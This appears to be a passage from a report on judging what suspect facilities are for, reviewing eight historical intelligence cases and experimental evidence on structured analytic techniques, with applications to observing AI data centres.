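Iraq's growth medium was an unusually easy case, because inspectors could demand records and count what was left. For most suspect sites, analysts had to judge from satellite images, a few reports and perhaps one informant, and any check came years later. For eight such sites, the public record is detailed enough to compare the judgement with what visitors, inspectors or journalists eventually learned. The five questions about an AI site apply to them too, except that analysts first asked what type of plant they were looking at.

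### Beam weapons in Kazakhstan

In the 1970s, American satellites photographed a strange facility near Semipalatinsk, where the Soviet Union tested nuclear weapons. The CIA did not know the facility's purpose and called it Unidentified Research and Development Facility Three. Major General George Keegan, the head of US Air Force intelligence, believed the Soviets were developing a weapon there that would destroy American missiles with a beam of charged particles. He made this claim publicly after retiring in January 1977.

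*The Death-Beam Gap* (Pike, 1992) compared Keegan's evidence with what visitors found at the site in September 1992. The Soviets had been testing nuclear rockets, which heat hydrogen in a reactor and blast it out of a nozzle.

| What Americans saw | How Keegan's side read it | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| A building about 210 metres long, reportedly with concrete walls 3 metres thick | Housing for a particle accelerator and its power supply | A hall for three test reactors |
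| Steel spheres about 18 metres across, for chambers dug in granite | Stores for the energy of nuclear explosions | Tanks for liquid hydrogen |
| Tank cars full of liquid hydrogen | Supplies for the tubes that would carry the beam | Supplies for the tanks |
| Five rings of sensors around the building | Instruments for tracking the beam | Radiation monitors |
| Large hydrogen flames | Beam tests | Rocket tests |

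Keegan's explanation needed a separate assumption for each row of the table, while a nuclear rocket explains every row. But Pike found no sign that anyone had suggested a nuclear rocket. The United States had closed its own nuclear rocket programme, and the Soviets hadn't announced theirs. Analysts can choose the best explanation they have thought of and still be wrong.

American analysts had come close to explaining one clue correctly. They first thought the sensors tracked clouds of hydrogen gas, but the rings were laid out so precisely that some analysts switched to the beam theory. The Soviets also scheduled reactor tests for when American imaging satellites weren't overhead. This made the site harder to understand, although a government would do the same for almost any secret project.

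Most of the American government, including President Carter, the defence secretary, the CIA and the acting head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, rejected Keegan's claim of a breakthrough. They were right, although they couldn't say what the site was for. Pike argues that the uproar gave political support to a large expansion of American work on beam and laser weapons, which became the basis for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile-defence programme of the 1980s.

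The Americans also argued about lasers at Sary Shagan, a missile-defence test range in Kazakhstan. According to the Soviet physicist Velikhov, in *Reference note*, US officials had repeatedly said that the lasers there could destroy satellites and would be able to destroy warheads in 1990. The Soviet government replied that the lasers only tracked satellites.

In July 1989, the Soviets let in ten Americans on a trip organised by the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group that favoured arms control. NRDC's *Sary Shagan* (1989) describes two low-power laser systems and gives the facility's purpose as laser radar research. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported the group's finding that the laser would have to be 1,000 times more powerful to damage a satellite. A Pentagon spokesman said there was "no change in our estimate".

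The Soviet account was also incomplete. At the range's Terra-3K complex, engineers worked on aiming anti-satellite weapons, using a laser of about 5 kilowatts in place of the much stronger one that a real weapon would need. So the Pentagon overestimated the lasers' power but had some reason to suspect weapons work. The visitors could see that the lasers were weak, but a weak laser looks much the same whether its owner wants to track satellites or eventually shoot at them.

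### A soil sample from Khartoum

On 7 August 1998, al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania. Thirteen days later, American cruise missiles destroyed Al-Shifa, a pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan. US officials believed that the factory was making an ingredient of the nerve gas VX with Osama bin Laden's money.

Their only physical evidence was soil that an agent had collected near the factory, which tested positive for EMPTA, a chemical used to make VX. To reach the American conclusion from this, an analyst had to assume that the agent had taken the soil from the right place, that the test was correct, that the chemical came from the factory, and that bin Laden had some stake in the work.

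*US evidence of terror links to blitzed medicine factory was `totally wrong'* (Marshall, 1999) quotes an unnamed intelligence official who gave further reasons after the strike. The official said that Sudan's military patrolled the site and that the Americans had seen none of its products on sale. Journalists soon established that the factory did make medicines. The Americans had also believed that it belonged to Sudan's state arms industry, but a Saudi businessman, Salah Idris, had bought it earlier that year. The agent who collected soil outside the factory could presumably also have asked pharmacies whether they sold its products.

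Idris's lawyers hired the investigators Kroll Associates. Kroll reported that the factory had no military guards and lacked the equipment to make any chemicals, and that nothing connected Idris to terrorism. A client with a claim for compensation paid for the investigation, though Marshall says Kroll set its own terms.

Idris also commissioned laboratory tests, described in *Analytical credibility* (Rouhi, 1999). Samples from the ruins contained neither EMPTA nor its breakdown product, EMPA. The absence of EMPTA means little, because when the laboratory added some to Sudanese soil, it could recover less than 2% after five days. The absence of EMPA is better evidence, since chemists expect it to last for years. British scientists had found a similar residue of the nerve agent sarin in an Iraqi village four years after a chemical attack.

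The same experiment raises a question about the American sample, because the laboratory reportedly analysed it a month after collection. Either the soil originally held a lot of EMPTA, the way the agent stored the sample slowed the breakdown, or the result was wrong. The United States didn't publish enough detail for outsiders to tell which.

The 9/11 Commission (2004), the official inquiry into the 2001 attacks, found that officials had heard warnings before the strike. Mary McCarthy, who oversaw intelligence programmes on the White House's national security staff, wrote that they would need "much better intelligence on this facility" before seriously considering any action. Senior State Department officials thought they had independent confirmation of the nerve gas claim, but the commission concluded that they and the White House were probably relying on the same report.

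Sandy Berger, the president's national security adviser, told the commission that he had thought about what would happen if the United States spared the factory and someone then released nerve gas in the New York subway. That possibility was a reason to act on weaker evidence, because a miss could have been much worse than a false alarm, but it wasn't evidence that the factory made nerve gas. The intelligence official quoted after the strike nonetheless said "with high confidence" that it produced the VX ingredient.

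The commission wrote in 2004 that no independent evidence had emerged to support the CIA's assessment. President Clinton and several of his advisers still defended it, as did Madeleine Albright, his secretary of state, according to the Sudan Tribune. Nobody has proved that EMPTA was never near the factory. But the Americans were wrong about who owned the factory and what it normally did, and the rest of their case depends on one soil sample that outsiders can't examine.

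### Empty tunnels at Kumchang-ni

Also in August 1998, the *New York Times* reported that American spy satellites had photographed thousands of North Koreans digging into a mountainside. According to the Nautilus Institute, a research group that was sceptical of the story, unnamed officials said intelligence analysts expected a new reactor and a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. Either one would have broken the Agreed Framework, the 1994 deal under which North Korea had frozen its plutonium programme. The US Defense Department denied the story was accurate.

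FAS's *Kumchangni* describes a claim by a South Korean opposition politician, Kim Deog-ryong, that the site would start operating in 2002 or 2003 and soon yield enough plutonium for eight to ten weapons a year. Kim cited a dam, electrical wiring and the presence of elite engineers as evidence. All three would fit a reactor, but they would also fit a hydroelectric plant, an underground factory or a military headquarters, so they did little to show which one North Korea was building.

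North Korea said the tunnels at Geumchang-ri were for storing food and asked for $300 million to let Americans inspect them. According to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, North Korea instead settled for 600,000 tons of food aid, worth about the same amount.

Fourteen Americans visited the North Korean site in May 1999. According to the U.S. State Department's account, reproduced in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999), they spent two days going back and forth through the tunnels, measured every underground area and filmed the main complex. Almost all the tunnels were bare rock, with no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment. The American experts concluded that the space was unsuitable for a plutonium reactor and poorly designed for reprocessing. A second team found the tunnels still empty a year later, according to the State Department's *State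 Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000).

Nine months passed between the newspaper report and the first visit, so North Korea had time to remove things. But it couldn't easily have changed the dimensions of a cavern, so the measurements are the strongest part of the finding. The visit didn't establish what the tunnels were for. The American experts noted that North Korea could still adapt them for a nuclear plant with substantial changes, and critics of the inspections made the same point.

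### Syria's reactor and Syria's cotton mill

Two buildings in Syria each seemed to match a known nuclear design. One was a reactor, and the other made cotton yarn.

Israel bombed the first, at Al Kibar, on 6 September 2007. In the U.S. government's *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), unnamed officials explained how they had identified it. They had known for years that North Korean nuclear specialists were working with Syria, and in 2005 they learned that a joint project was somewhere in the eastern province of Deir al-Zor. They searched satellite images and found a large unidentified building near the Euphrates.

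The analysts couldn't tell from the images what the building was. A reactor normally has a massive electricity supply, ventilation and, above all, a cooling system, and they could see none of these. Syria had put thin walls and a false roof around the reactor hall to change its outline, and had run pipes up a canyon to carry river water to an underground tank. An operator who took this much trouble could also hide an AI data centre from analysts looking for cooling equipment.

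In the spring of 2007, the Americans obtained dozens of photographs taken on the ground, some inside the building while it was under construction. They checked that the windows, doors and holes in the walls matched the satellite images. One photograph showed the top of the reactor vessel, with openings for control rods and fuel arranged similarly to those in North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon, which had made the plutonium for the country's bombs. Only North Korea had built a reactor of this type in the previous 35 years.

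The analysts also considered other explanations. The site had no power lines to carry electricity from a power plant, and no fuel tanks or turbines for an oil-fired one. They found no irrigation pipes, and thought the reactor less suitable for research than facilities Syria already had. They also asked whether North Korea was building it in Syria for its own use, but judged that unlikely.

The officials had high confidence that the building was a reactor. At the time of the strike, they had medium confidence that North Koreans were helping to build it, and their confidence rose afterwards. They had only low confidence that the reactor was for weapons, for the reasons Hayden had given President Bush. A reporter asked where the fuel would come from, and got no answer.

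After President Bashar al-Assad fell in 2024, Syria's new government invited the IAEA to investigate. *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (Liechtenstein, 2026) reports that inspectors confirmed in August 2026 that the buried cooling system was consistent with a reactor. At a previously undeclared site, they had to tear down walls to reach about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal. Fuel rods made up 55 tonnes of this, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN report says Syria was building nuclear reactor*. The Yongbyon reactor holds about 50 tonnes, so Syria had roughly enough for one full load.

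The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (c)* (2026) says the IAEA had confirmed the reactor, a plant that made its fuel, and a place where Syria stored the fuel. It doesn't mention a reprocessing plant or any work on a bomb. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said the reactor's design was very efficient for making weapons material, but added that "intentions cannot be judged". Reuters' *IAEA board draws line under past Syrian nuclear activities* (2026) reported that the agency's board then ended its 2011 finding that Syria was breaking its obligations.

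The Americans were therefore right about the building. They were probably right about weapons too, since it is hard to think of another reason for Syria to secretly build a reactor that made no electricity. But even with full access to the site, the case for a weapons purpose remains an inference from the reactor's design and the secrecy around it.

IAEA investigators became interested in the second building because they thought A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who had sold centrifuge technology to Libya, might have had another customer. In 2006 a Kuwaiti newspaper claimed that Syria had a secret nuclear programme in the city of Al-Hasakah. According to Butler (2011), investigators studied satellite images and settled on the city's largest industrial complex. *AP On Hasaka* (Arms Control Wonk, 2011) quotes an investigator's account that the complex's layout seemed to match Khan's plans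 for Libya "almost exactly".

According to CBS News, the IAEA also had letters between Khan and a Syrian official, written after Pakistan's 1998 nuclear tests, in which the official proposed scientific cooperation. Israel's bombing of Al Kibar had also made a second Syrian nuclear site seem more plausible. Officials accepted that the complex was now a cotton-spinning plant and that there was no sign it had ever done nuclear work, but they suspected Syria had planned it as an enrichment plant.

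The Associated Press published the story in early November 2011, and its claim was discredited within about a week. The blog Arms Control Wonk had found the factory's website, which a German journalist, Paul-Anton Krüger, used to track down the original chief engineer. Arms Control Wonk's *Closing The File On Hasaka* (2011) published the engineer's account that the plant had always made textiles. The Associated Press' *Engineer* then reported that he said it was finished in 1981, before investigators think Khan entered the nuclear black market. If so, the builders couldn't have used Khan's plans, and the resemblance was a coincidence.

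The coincidence is less surprising given how investigators found it. They started with a plan and looked for a building that fitted, and a search like that turns up innocent matches, as in the example of the 2,000 industrial buildings. At Al Kibar, a photograph taken inside a particular building matched a particular reactor in the pattern of openings in the reactor vessel. That is stronger evidence than a shared floor plan, because a textile mill can have the same layout as an enrichment plant but would not need openings for control rods.

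The Carnegie Endowment's *Uranium Enrichment Program in Syria* (2011) noted that the complex was much larger than Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, a difference that investigators could have given more weight. The construction date would have been more useful, and anyone could have asked for it without access to the building.

### Fordow's size

In September 2009, President Obama and the leaders of Britain and France announced that Iran was building a secret enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, near the city of Qom. Iran had told the IAEA about it a few days earlier, probably because it knew that Western agencies had found the site. Both sides therefore agreed that it was an enrichment plant but disagreed about its purpose, which is difficult to determine. As the US officials explained in their briefing on Syria, uranium for a power station needs enrichment to almost 4%, and the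 same machines can continue enriching it to the 90% used in weapons.

Obama said the size and configuration of Iran's Fordow enrichment plant were inconsistent with a peaceful programme. The plant had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, each able to do at most about one separative work unit (the standard measure of enrichment) per year. A large power reactor needs more than 100,000 units a year, so Fordow would have taken over 30 years to produce one year's fuel. Enriching natural uranium for a bomb takes about 5,000 units, which Fordow could have done in less than two years. Starting with reactor fuel would have been faster, because most of the enrichment work would already have been done.

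Iran replied that Fordow was a backup. It said it wanted a protected place where enrichment could continue if it lost Natanz, because Israel and the United States had threatened to bomb its nuclear sites. Fordow's small size was strong evidence against a plant meant to fuel power stations, but much weaker evidence against Iran's explanation, because a backup meant to preserve expertise can be small.

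The backup explanation has other problems. Iran could have declared the plant from the start and still put it under a mountain. It also changed the plant's declared purpose several times, and in 2011 announced plans to enrich uranium to 20% there. It stopped enrichment at Fordow under the 2015 nuclear agreement, but resumed in 2019 and in 2022 reached 60% there, a level no power station needs.

The most direct evidence of purpose came from documents that Israel took from Iran in 2018. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, concluded from them that Iran had originally designed the tunnels to make weapons-grade uranium, under a programme it wound down in 2003. Iran says the documents are fake. If they are genuine, they show what Iran first planned the site for, but not what it wanted the site for in 2009. Israel attacked Natanz in June 2025 and the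 United States bombed Fordow nine days later, so Iran's fear of attack was well founded, whether or not that fear was why it built the plant.

### The long argument over Kangson

Kangson, a complex on the edge of Pyongyang, became public in 2018, when American press reports and independent analysts described it as a secret enrichment plant. US intelligence reportedly believed it had been running for years. Outside experts were divided because, from above, it looked like a large industrial hall with a wall around it.

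The best-known doubter was Olli Heinonen, a former deputy head of the IAEA. He argued in 2020 that the site lacked features he would expect of an enrichment plant and was more likely a workshop for making centrifuge parts. At first, the IAEA also described the site's characteristics without being certain what it was.

In September 2024, North Korean state media published photographs of Kim Jong Un walking among rows of centrifuges. Two months later, the IAEA said the room was consistent with the structure of the main building at Kangson and a newly built annex, which supported its assessment that the complex was an enrichment plant. Two years after the photographs, the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6*, citing the IAEA, refers to the "expanded operation of the uranium enrichment facility at Kangson" as fact. No inspector has been inside. The photographs came from a government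 that likes to exaggerate its strength, but to fake them it would have had to build a centrifuge hall that fitted the dimensions of a real building.

Heinonen's argument was sensible, and a similar one would have been right at Al-Hasakah. An enrichment plant needs supporting equipment, so the absence of that equipment should count against the theory that a site is one. But analysts can put too much weight on whether a site has the expected visible features. They learn what an enrichment plant looks like mostly from declared plants, and North Korea had good reason to disguise this one.

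### What the cases have in common

| Site | What observers suspected | Main evidence | Later finding | Which question went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semipalatinsk | Beam weapon, according to Keegan | Satellite images, hydrogen | Nuclear rocket tests | Work done there |
| Sary Shagan | Lasers that could damage satellites | Lasers at a missile-defence range | Lasers far too weak, though some served weapons research | Size, in the sense of power |
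| Al-Shifa | Nerve gas ingredient for bin Laden | One soil sample | A medicine factory, with no support for the claim | Owner and work, probably purpose |
| Kumchang-ni | Reactor and reprocessing plant | Satellite images of digging | Empty, unsuitable tunnels | Type of plant |
| Al Kibar | Reactor, probably for weapons | Interior photographs checked against satellite images | Reactor, fuel plant and fuel | None, though purpose is still an inference |
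| Al-Hasakah | Planned enrichment plant | Building layout, a newspaper report | Textile factory | Type of plant |
| Fordow | Enrichment plant for weapons | Size and secrecy | Enrichment plant, with disputed documents on its purpose | None established |
| Kangson | Enrichment plant | Intelligence reports, satellite images | Enrichment plant, according to the IAEA | None for US agencies, type of plant for the doubters |

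Observers eventually determined what type of plant each site was, except at Kumchang-ni, where the tunnels were too unfinished to be any kind of plant. Purpose was much harder to determine. The type is beyond serious dispute at Al Kibar and Fordow, but people still infer what each government wanted from the site's design, size and secrecy, much as they did at the beginning.

The judgement that turned out best, about Al Kibar, depended on photographs from inside the building. Analysts had satellite images earlier, but couldn't tell from those alone what the site was. At Semipalatinsk, Kumchang-ni and Al-Hasakah, observers judged the type of plant mainly from what they could see from above, and were wrong each time. Kangson is a reason not to make this a rule, since the suspicion there was right. But US agencies may have had better sources on Kangson than the public did, in which case satellite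 images were never their main evidence.

Secrecy was a poor guide to what a site was for. The Soviets hid their rocket tests, Syria hid a reactor, and North Korea refused access to empty tunnels. Governments conceal innocent or merely embarrassing things as well as dangerous ones, as in the case of the Iraqi aluminium tubes.

Relying on a single source did the most harm at Al-Shifa, where one soil sample reached officials by more than one route and so looked like several pieces of evidence. At Al-Hasakah, investigators chose which city to search from the newspaper report, then found a suspicious building there. The building and the report weren't independent clues, because investigators wouldn't have examined the building without the report. At Al Kibar, analysts could check the photographs against satellite images that came from a different source and that nobody had chosen to fit them.

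### Why there is no error rate for sites

Observers raised a clear false alarm at about half the sites in the table above, but this does not show that such judgements are wrong half the time.

These cases are famous, usually because they were controversial, so they may not show how often analysts are wrong. If analysts judge 200 sites and get 10 wrong, their error rate is 5%. But if 60% of the errors and only 3% of the correct judgements become public, people will hear of 6 errors and about 6 successes, and the error rate will look like about 50%. These numbers are invented, but the effect could be this large, because newspapers rarely report that a site was correctly judged to be a warehouse. Selection can also make an agency look better than it is, if it publicises its successes and classifies its failures. The Al Kibar briefing was a government's own presentation of a success.

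Errors also become known only if someone checks. Kumchang-ni could be checked only after North Korea opened it, Americans understood Semipalatinsk only after the Soviet Union collapsed, and inspectors could dig at Al Kibar only after Assad fell. Mistaken judgements about sites in countries that stay closed may never be discovered, so nobody can count them.

Misses are even harder to count, because a site that no one has noticed isn't on any list. Syria began building its reactor in 2001, and the Americans identified it only in 2007, when it was almost ready to run. A store of 73 tonnes of uranium stayed hidden for another 19 years, until Syria's new government told the IAEA about it. If Assad had kept power, a table like this one would not show that observers had missed it.

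In *Misestimation* (2014), Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount reviewed American estimates of foreign nuclear weapons programmes and found that agencies overestimated the progress of some countries and underestimated that of others. This suggests that agencies don't assume the worst every time, so an overseer can't correct their estimates by always adjusting in the same direction.

But Montgomery and Mount studied countries, and an agency that is right about a country can still misjudge a particular site there. American officials were right in 1998 to think that North Korea still wanted nuclear weapons, which it first tested in 2006, but they were wrong about Kumchang-ni. An agency could also identify every known plant correctly and still misjudge how soon a country would have a bomb.

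David Mandel and Alan Barnes measured something closer to an error rate in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014), where they checked 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports against what happened. The forecasts were very well calibrated. Good calibration means that events called 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, as events they thought likely happened even more often than they had said. They also rarely gave probabilities near 50%, which would have been a safe way to avoid being badly wrong.

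This is encouraging, and the sample is much better than eight famous sites because Mandel and Barnes didn't choose forecasts for being notorious. However, forecasts usually concern events that everyone can see, such as whether a government will lose power by a certain date, so analysts find out whether they were right and can learn from it. The purpose of a building may stay unknown for decades, and its owner may try to mislead analysts. Good calibration on elections and wars may not carry over to judgements about suspect sites, particularly if the analysts have never found out whether their earlier judgements were right.

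An agency could work out the missing error rate from its own files. It would need every judgement of a site's purpose that it had recorded before the answer was known, including the routine ones, and the probability it assigned to each. It would then have to check a random sample of the sites, rather than the ones that had caused trouble. Even then, the error rate would cover only sites the agency had looked at.

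## Do structured analytic techniques make these judgements more accurate?

American and British intelligence agencies have mostly tried to misjudge fewer sites by using structured analytic techniques, which are step-by-step procedures for exposing assumptions and reducing bias. In 2004, after the September 11 attacks and the mistakes over Iraq's weapons, Congress required American analysts to use the techniques, which had been largely optional. According to *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018), agencies adopted most of the techniques because they looked sensible, but did little to test whether they worked.

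### How the techniques work

In a key assumptions check, analysts write down what they have taken for granted, then ask how they know each item and what would change if it were false. For Huawei's campus at Horinger, the type of chip would be near the top of the list. Richards Heuer recommends something similar in the closing chapter of *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), a collection of articles he wrote for his colleagues at the CIA. He warns that an analyst's conclusions may come from assumptions rather than the evidence.

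Before looking for evidence, analysts write an indicator list of what they expect to see if an explanation is true. An observer who suspects that a company is preparing a large training run might list new cable trenches between its buildings and a cut in the capacity it offers customers. Writing the list first makes it harder to decide afterwards that whatever turned up was suspicious.

In devil's advocacy, one analyst argues against the prevailing view, whether or not they believe the argument. In a check for deception, analysts ask whether the operator has a motive to mislead them, a way to plant evidence, and enough to gain to make deception worthwhile.

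The best-known technique is the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which Heuer designed to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports what one already believes. The analyst lists the plausible explanations and the relevant evidence, then draws a matrix with a column for each explanation and a row for each piece of evidence. The analyst works across each row, rating how consistent the evidence is with each explanation, and deletes rows that fit them all equally well. The explanation with the least evidence against it ranks highest. The analyst then checks whether the result depends on one or two items, reports on all the explanations, and lists future observations that would change the ranking. Heuer calls ACH a "surprisingly effective, proven process" in his chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*.

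In the version that British trainers taught in the 2018 experiment, analysts rate each piece of evidence from −2 (highly inconsistent with an explanation) to 2 (highly consistent), but only the negative ratings count. Mandel and colleagues point out that an explanation with four ratings of 2 and one of −2 ranks below one with three 0s, a 1 and a −1. They suspect that this rule misapplies the philosopher Karl Popper's point that a single black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white. A claim about one building is not universal, and a single inconsistent observation rarely disproves it.

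### One site and four explanations

Suppose an observer finds a 150-megawatt site and thinks it might serve customers, train a frontier model (one of the most capable models), do military computing, or mine cryptocurrency. For each of six observations, the table gives an invented probability of seeing it at each type of site, followed by an ACH rating. A probability of 5% or less is rated highly inconsistent (−2), one above 5% and up to 30% is rated inconsistent (−1), and anything higher is rated 0 because evidence supporting an explanation doesn't count.

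| Observation | Serving | Frontier training | Military | Mining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cooling and a large substation | 90% (0) | 90% (0) | 90% (0) | 90% (0) |
| Far from any city | 60% (0) | 60% (0) | 60% (0) | 60% (0) |
| Owner bought the land through a shell company | 50% (0) | 50% (0) | 50% (0) | 50% (0) |
| Backup generators for the whole site | 60% (0) | 60% (0) | 60% (0) | 5% (−2) |
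| Many fibre links between the buildings | 20% (−1) | 60% (0) | 20% (−1) | 5% (−2) |
| Job advertisements at the site that require a security clearance | 10% (−1) | 10% (−1) | 50% (0) | 1% (−2) |
| **ACH total** | −2 | −1 | −1 | −6 |
| **Share of similar sites, before any evidence** | 60% | 15% | 5% | 20% |
| **Probability by Bayes' rule** | 46% | 35% | 19% | under 1% |

The top three rows don't help distinguish between the hypotheses, so the observer could delete them without changing either result. This includes the shell company, even though that sort of detail can make a site seem sinister. The generators count against mining but don't help the observer choose among the other three hypotheses.

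ACH ranks training and military computing joint first, ahead of serving, whereas Bayes' rule makes serving the most likely explanation. The rankings differ mainly because ACH does not account for how common each type of site is, and in this example military sites are only a twelfth as common as serving sites. If all four types were equally common, Bayes' rule would put military computing first, at 56%, and serving at 11%.

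The ratings are also coarse. A −1 in the table can mean a probability of 10% or 20%, and an observer who rated 10% as highly inconsistent would have put military computing alone in first place. Mandel and colleagues describe three imaginary analysts who agree about the evidence but differ over when to give a −2. One ranks explanation A below B, another ranks them equal, and the third ranks A above B.

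The odds method needs 24 probabilities and four starting shares, and at a real site most of those would be guesses. The calculation also assumes that the observations are independent. Its answers add up to 100% only because the table leaves out any purpose nobody thought of, and at Semipalatinsk the correct purpose would have been left out.

The ACH step of removing one row of evidence at a time is worth doing whichever method the observer uses. Here it shows that the military explanation depends almost entirely on the job advertisements. Without them, its probability falls from 19% to about 5%. The observer should read those advertisements closely before doing anything else, because even sales jobs can require a security clearance.

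### What happened when researchers tested ACH

In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004) asked 24 employees of a research company, half of them former intelligence analysts, to choose among three explanations for the 1989 explosion aboard the battleship USS Iowa: a crewman had rammed the gunpowder in too hard, friction had caused a spark, or someone had planted a device. (The experiment also appeared in a journal in 2008, with Paul Lehner as first author.) Everyone read 60 pieces of evidence in four rounds, and half the participants used ACH. The researchers arranged the evidence so that friction looked like the weakest explanation at first and the strongest by the end.

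On average, both groups still had the most confidence in the ramming explanation at the end. The researchers also measured how strongly participants' confidence in an explanation correlated with the weight they then gave to new evidence for it. Among people with no experience as analysts, the correlation was 0.77 without ACH and 0.19 with it, a large improvement. Among experienced analysts, it was 0.18 without ACH and 0.30 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

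Each of those four figures comes from only five or seven people. Nobody has conclusively established what caused the explosion, so the experiment couldn't show whether ACH made anyone more accurate. An earlier experiment by Folker, which Cheikes and colleagues describe, used problems that had correct answers, and ACH helped analysts with one problem but not with another.

Mandel and colleagues tested ACH on a task with a calculable answer. Fifty British analysts, with an average of 14 months' experience, read about a captured man who belonged to one of four fictional tribes. They learned how common each tribe was and how often its members had each of 12 traits, such as speaking a certain language. By Bayes' rule, the chance that he belonged to the likeliest tribe, the Conda, was 46%. Half the analysts had just been trained in ACH and used it, while the others worked however they liked.

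The ACH group did slightly worse. Their probabilities were wrong by 26 percentage points on average, compared with 21 for the other group, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Both groups gave the four tribes probabilities that added up to far more than 100%, averaging 177% with ACH and 154% without. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* gives a likely reason why ACH doesn't prevent this: analysts using it never have to write the probabilities down or check that they add up to 100%.

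ACH did make analysts much better at telling which traits were informative (a correlation of 0.68 with the correct values, against 0.17 without it). But those who judged the traits well were hardly any more accurate about the tribe, so the benefit was lost somewhere between rating the evidence and combining it.

The same analysts' written work suggests where the problems arose. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, found that only 5 of the 25 ACH users followed the rule of counting only the evidence against each tribe. Only 3 took account of how common the tribes were, compared with 13 of the 25 analysts who had no training. Nine ACH users gave a final answer that didn't match their own matrix. Nine of the 25 ACH users picked the right tribe, as did 8 of the 24 untrained analysts who gave an answer. Guessing would have produced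 about six correct answers in each group.

The experiment therefore tested ACH as analysts use it, which may differ from ACH as Heuer intended. That is the more useful test for an agency, because analysts who depart from the method on the day of their training, with an instruction sheet in front of them, probably won't follow it more strictly at work.

According to ScienceGate's *serial position effects*, Martha Whitesmith's 2016 experiment used a disguised version of a real intelligence case to test for confirmation bias and for effects of the order in which evidence arrived. ACH did not significantly reduce either. The sample was small enough to miss a moderate benefit, so this result, like the others, is stronger evidence against a large improvement than against a small one.

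Dhami and colleagues also cite a 2018 critique by Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock, who object to structured techniques in general. They worry that a procedure meant to correct one bias can push analysts into the opposite one. Analysts who learn to distrust their confidence may become too timid, and nobody will notice unless someone measures it. They also argue that splitting a judgement into many small ratings may add random error, because each rating is another chance to be inconsistent. The written work fits this argument, since only one of the 25 ACH users rated the evidence consistently.

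### Averaging and recalibrating judgements

Mandel and colleagues got much larger improvements by adjusting the analysts' answers afterwards. They recalibrated each set of probabilities so that it added up to 100%. If an analyst gave the tribes 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, for example, they subtracted 5 points from each. This cut the average error from 23 points to 15. Averaging the recalibrated answers of all 50 analysts cut it to 9, a total reduction of 61%. Averaging three analysts' answers achieved most of the benefit.

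That figure makes the analysts look better than they were. Random numbers improved by a similar amount when the researchers treated them the same way, because averaging pulls extreme answers towards the middle. Someone who knew nothing and gave each tribe 25% would have been wrong by 13.5 points on average, less than the typical analyst even after recalibration. But the average of all 50 analysts beat this, and it also ranked the tribes more accurately, which averaging random numbers didn't do. So the analysts did know something, but it was hard to see until the researchers combined their answers.

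This would be easy to copy for a data centre. Three observers could write down probabilities for the same list of explanations before discussing them, scale each set to add up to 100%, and average the results. Averaging would reduce errors that differ between observers, but not errors they share, such as believing the same mistaken article.

Agencies can also use their analysts' track records to recalibrate forecasts. The Canadian forecasts that Mandel and Barnes studied were underconfident, so making them more extreme would have made them more accurate. But *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of overconfidence among about 2,000 national security officials, notes that forecasts by thousands of volunteers in the Good Judgment Project tended to be overconfident. Applying the Canadian correction to forecasts like those would make them less accurate. An agency therefore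 has to know whether its own analysts are overconfident or underconfident, and it usually doesn't know this for judgements about what a suspect site is for.

There is also some evidence for forecasting methods. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that less than an hour of training in probability improved people's forecasts of world events by 6% to 11%. Mandel and colleagues also cite a study in which American analysts forecast more accurately in a classified prediction market, which pools participants' forecasts, than by conventional analysis. Mandel (2019) later advised readers to be somewhat sceptical of that result and of the idea that pooling explained it. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) argues that agencies should combine structured techniques with forecasting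 methods. That seems sensible, because ACH alone produces no probability that anyone could later score.

Language models could fill in an ACH matrix quickly and follow every step, which the British analysts did not. The personal project site mattdot proposes an experiment comparing a model's answer when simply asked for the most likely explanation with its answer after working through ACH. The proposed cases include historical intelligence failures, which a model has probably read about during training, so a fair test would need cases whose answers it couldn't have seen.

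### What defenders of the techniques say

Some defenders think accuracy is the wrong test. Gustafson, in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, accepts that accuracy may improve only modestly, but argues that the main value is better and more transparent reasoning. A structured assessment leaves a record that colleagues can check, revise as events develop, and learn from. Heuer also recommended ACH for controversial questions partly because it leaves an audit trail.

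This is a good argument in principle, because a critic of the matrix above can dispute the 20% for fibre links at a serving site without guessing what the observer was thinking. But a record is useful only if it shows how the analyst reached the conclusion, and the matrices didn't show this for the nine British analysts whose answers contradicted them. The odds method also leaves a record, which is more precise than a matrix.

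Artner, Girven and Bruce compared the contents of real intelligence reports in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2016), a small pilot study for RAND, an American research organisation. Reports that used the techniques generally covered a broader range of outcomes and implications than those that didn't. Some reports that used them, though, left their key assumptions and logic unclear, which weakens the claim about records. The study didn't check whether the reports were right. Artner and colleagues also found that American agencies were using the techniques more and more but didn't systematically evaluate them.

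Defenders also say that laboratory puzzles are too tidy, because real analysts don't get exact percentages, a complete list of explanations or a source known to be truthful. Mandel and colleagues reply that a method that fails on an easy problem is unlikely to work on a messy one. In *Predicting Serial Position Effects*, Whitesmith pooled earlier studies and found no compelling evidence that these biases work differently in intelligence analysis than elsewhere.

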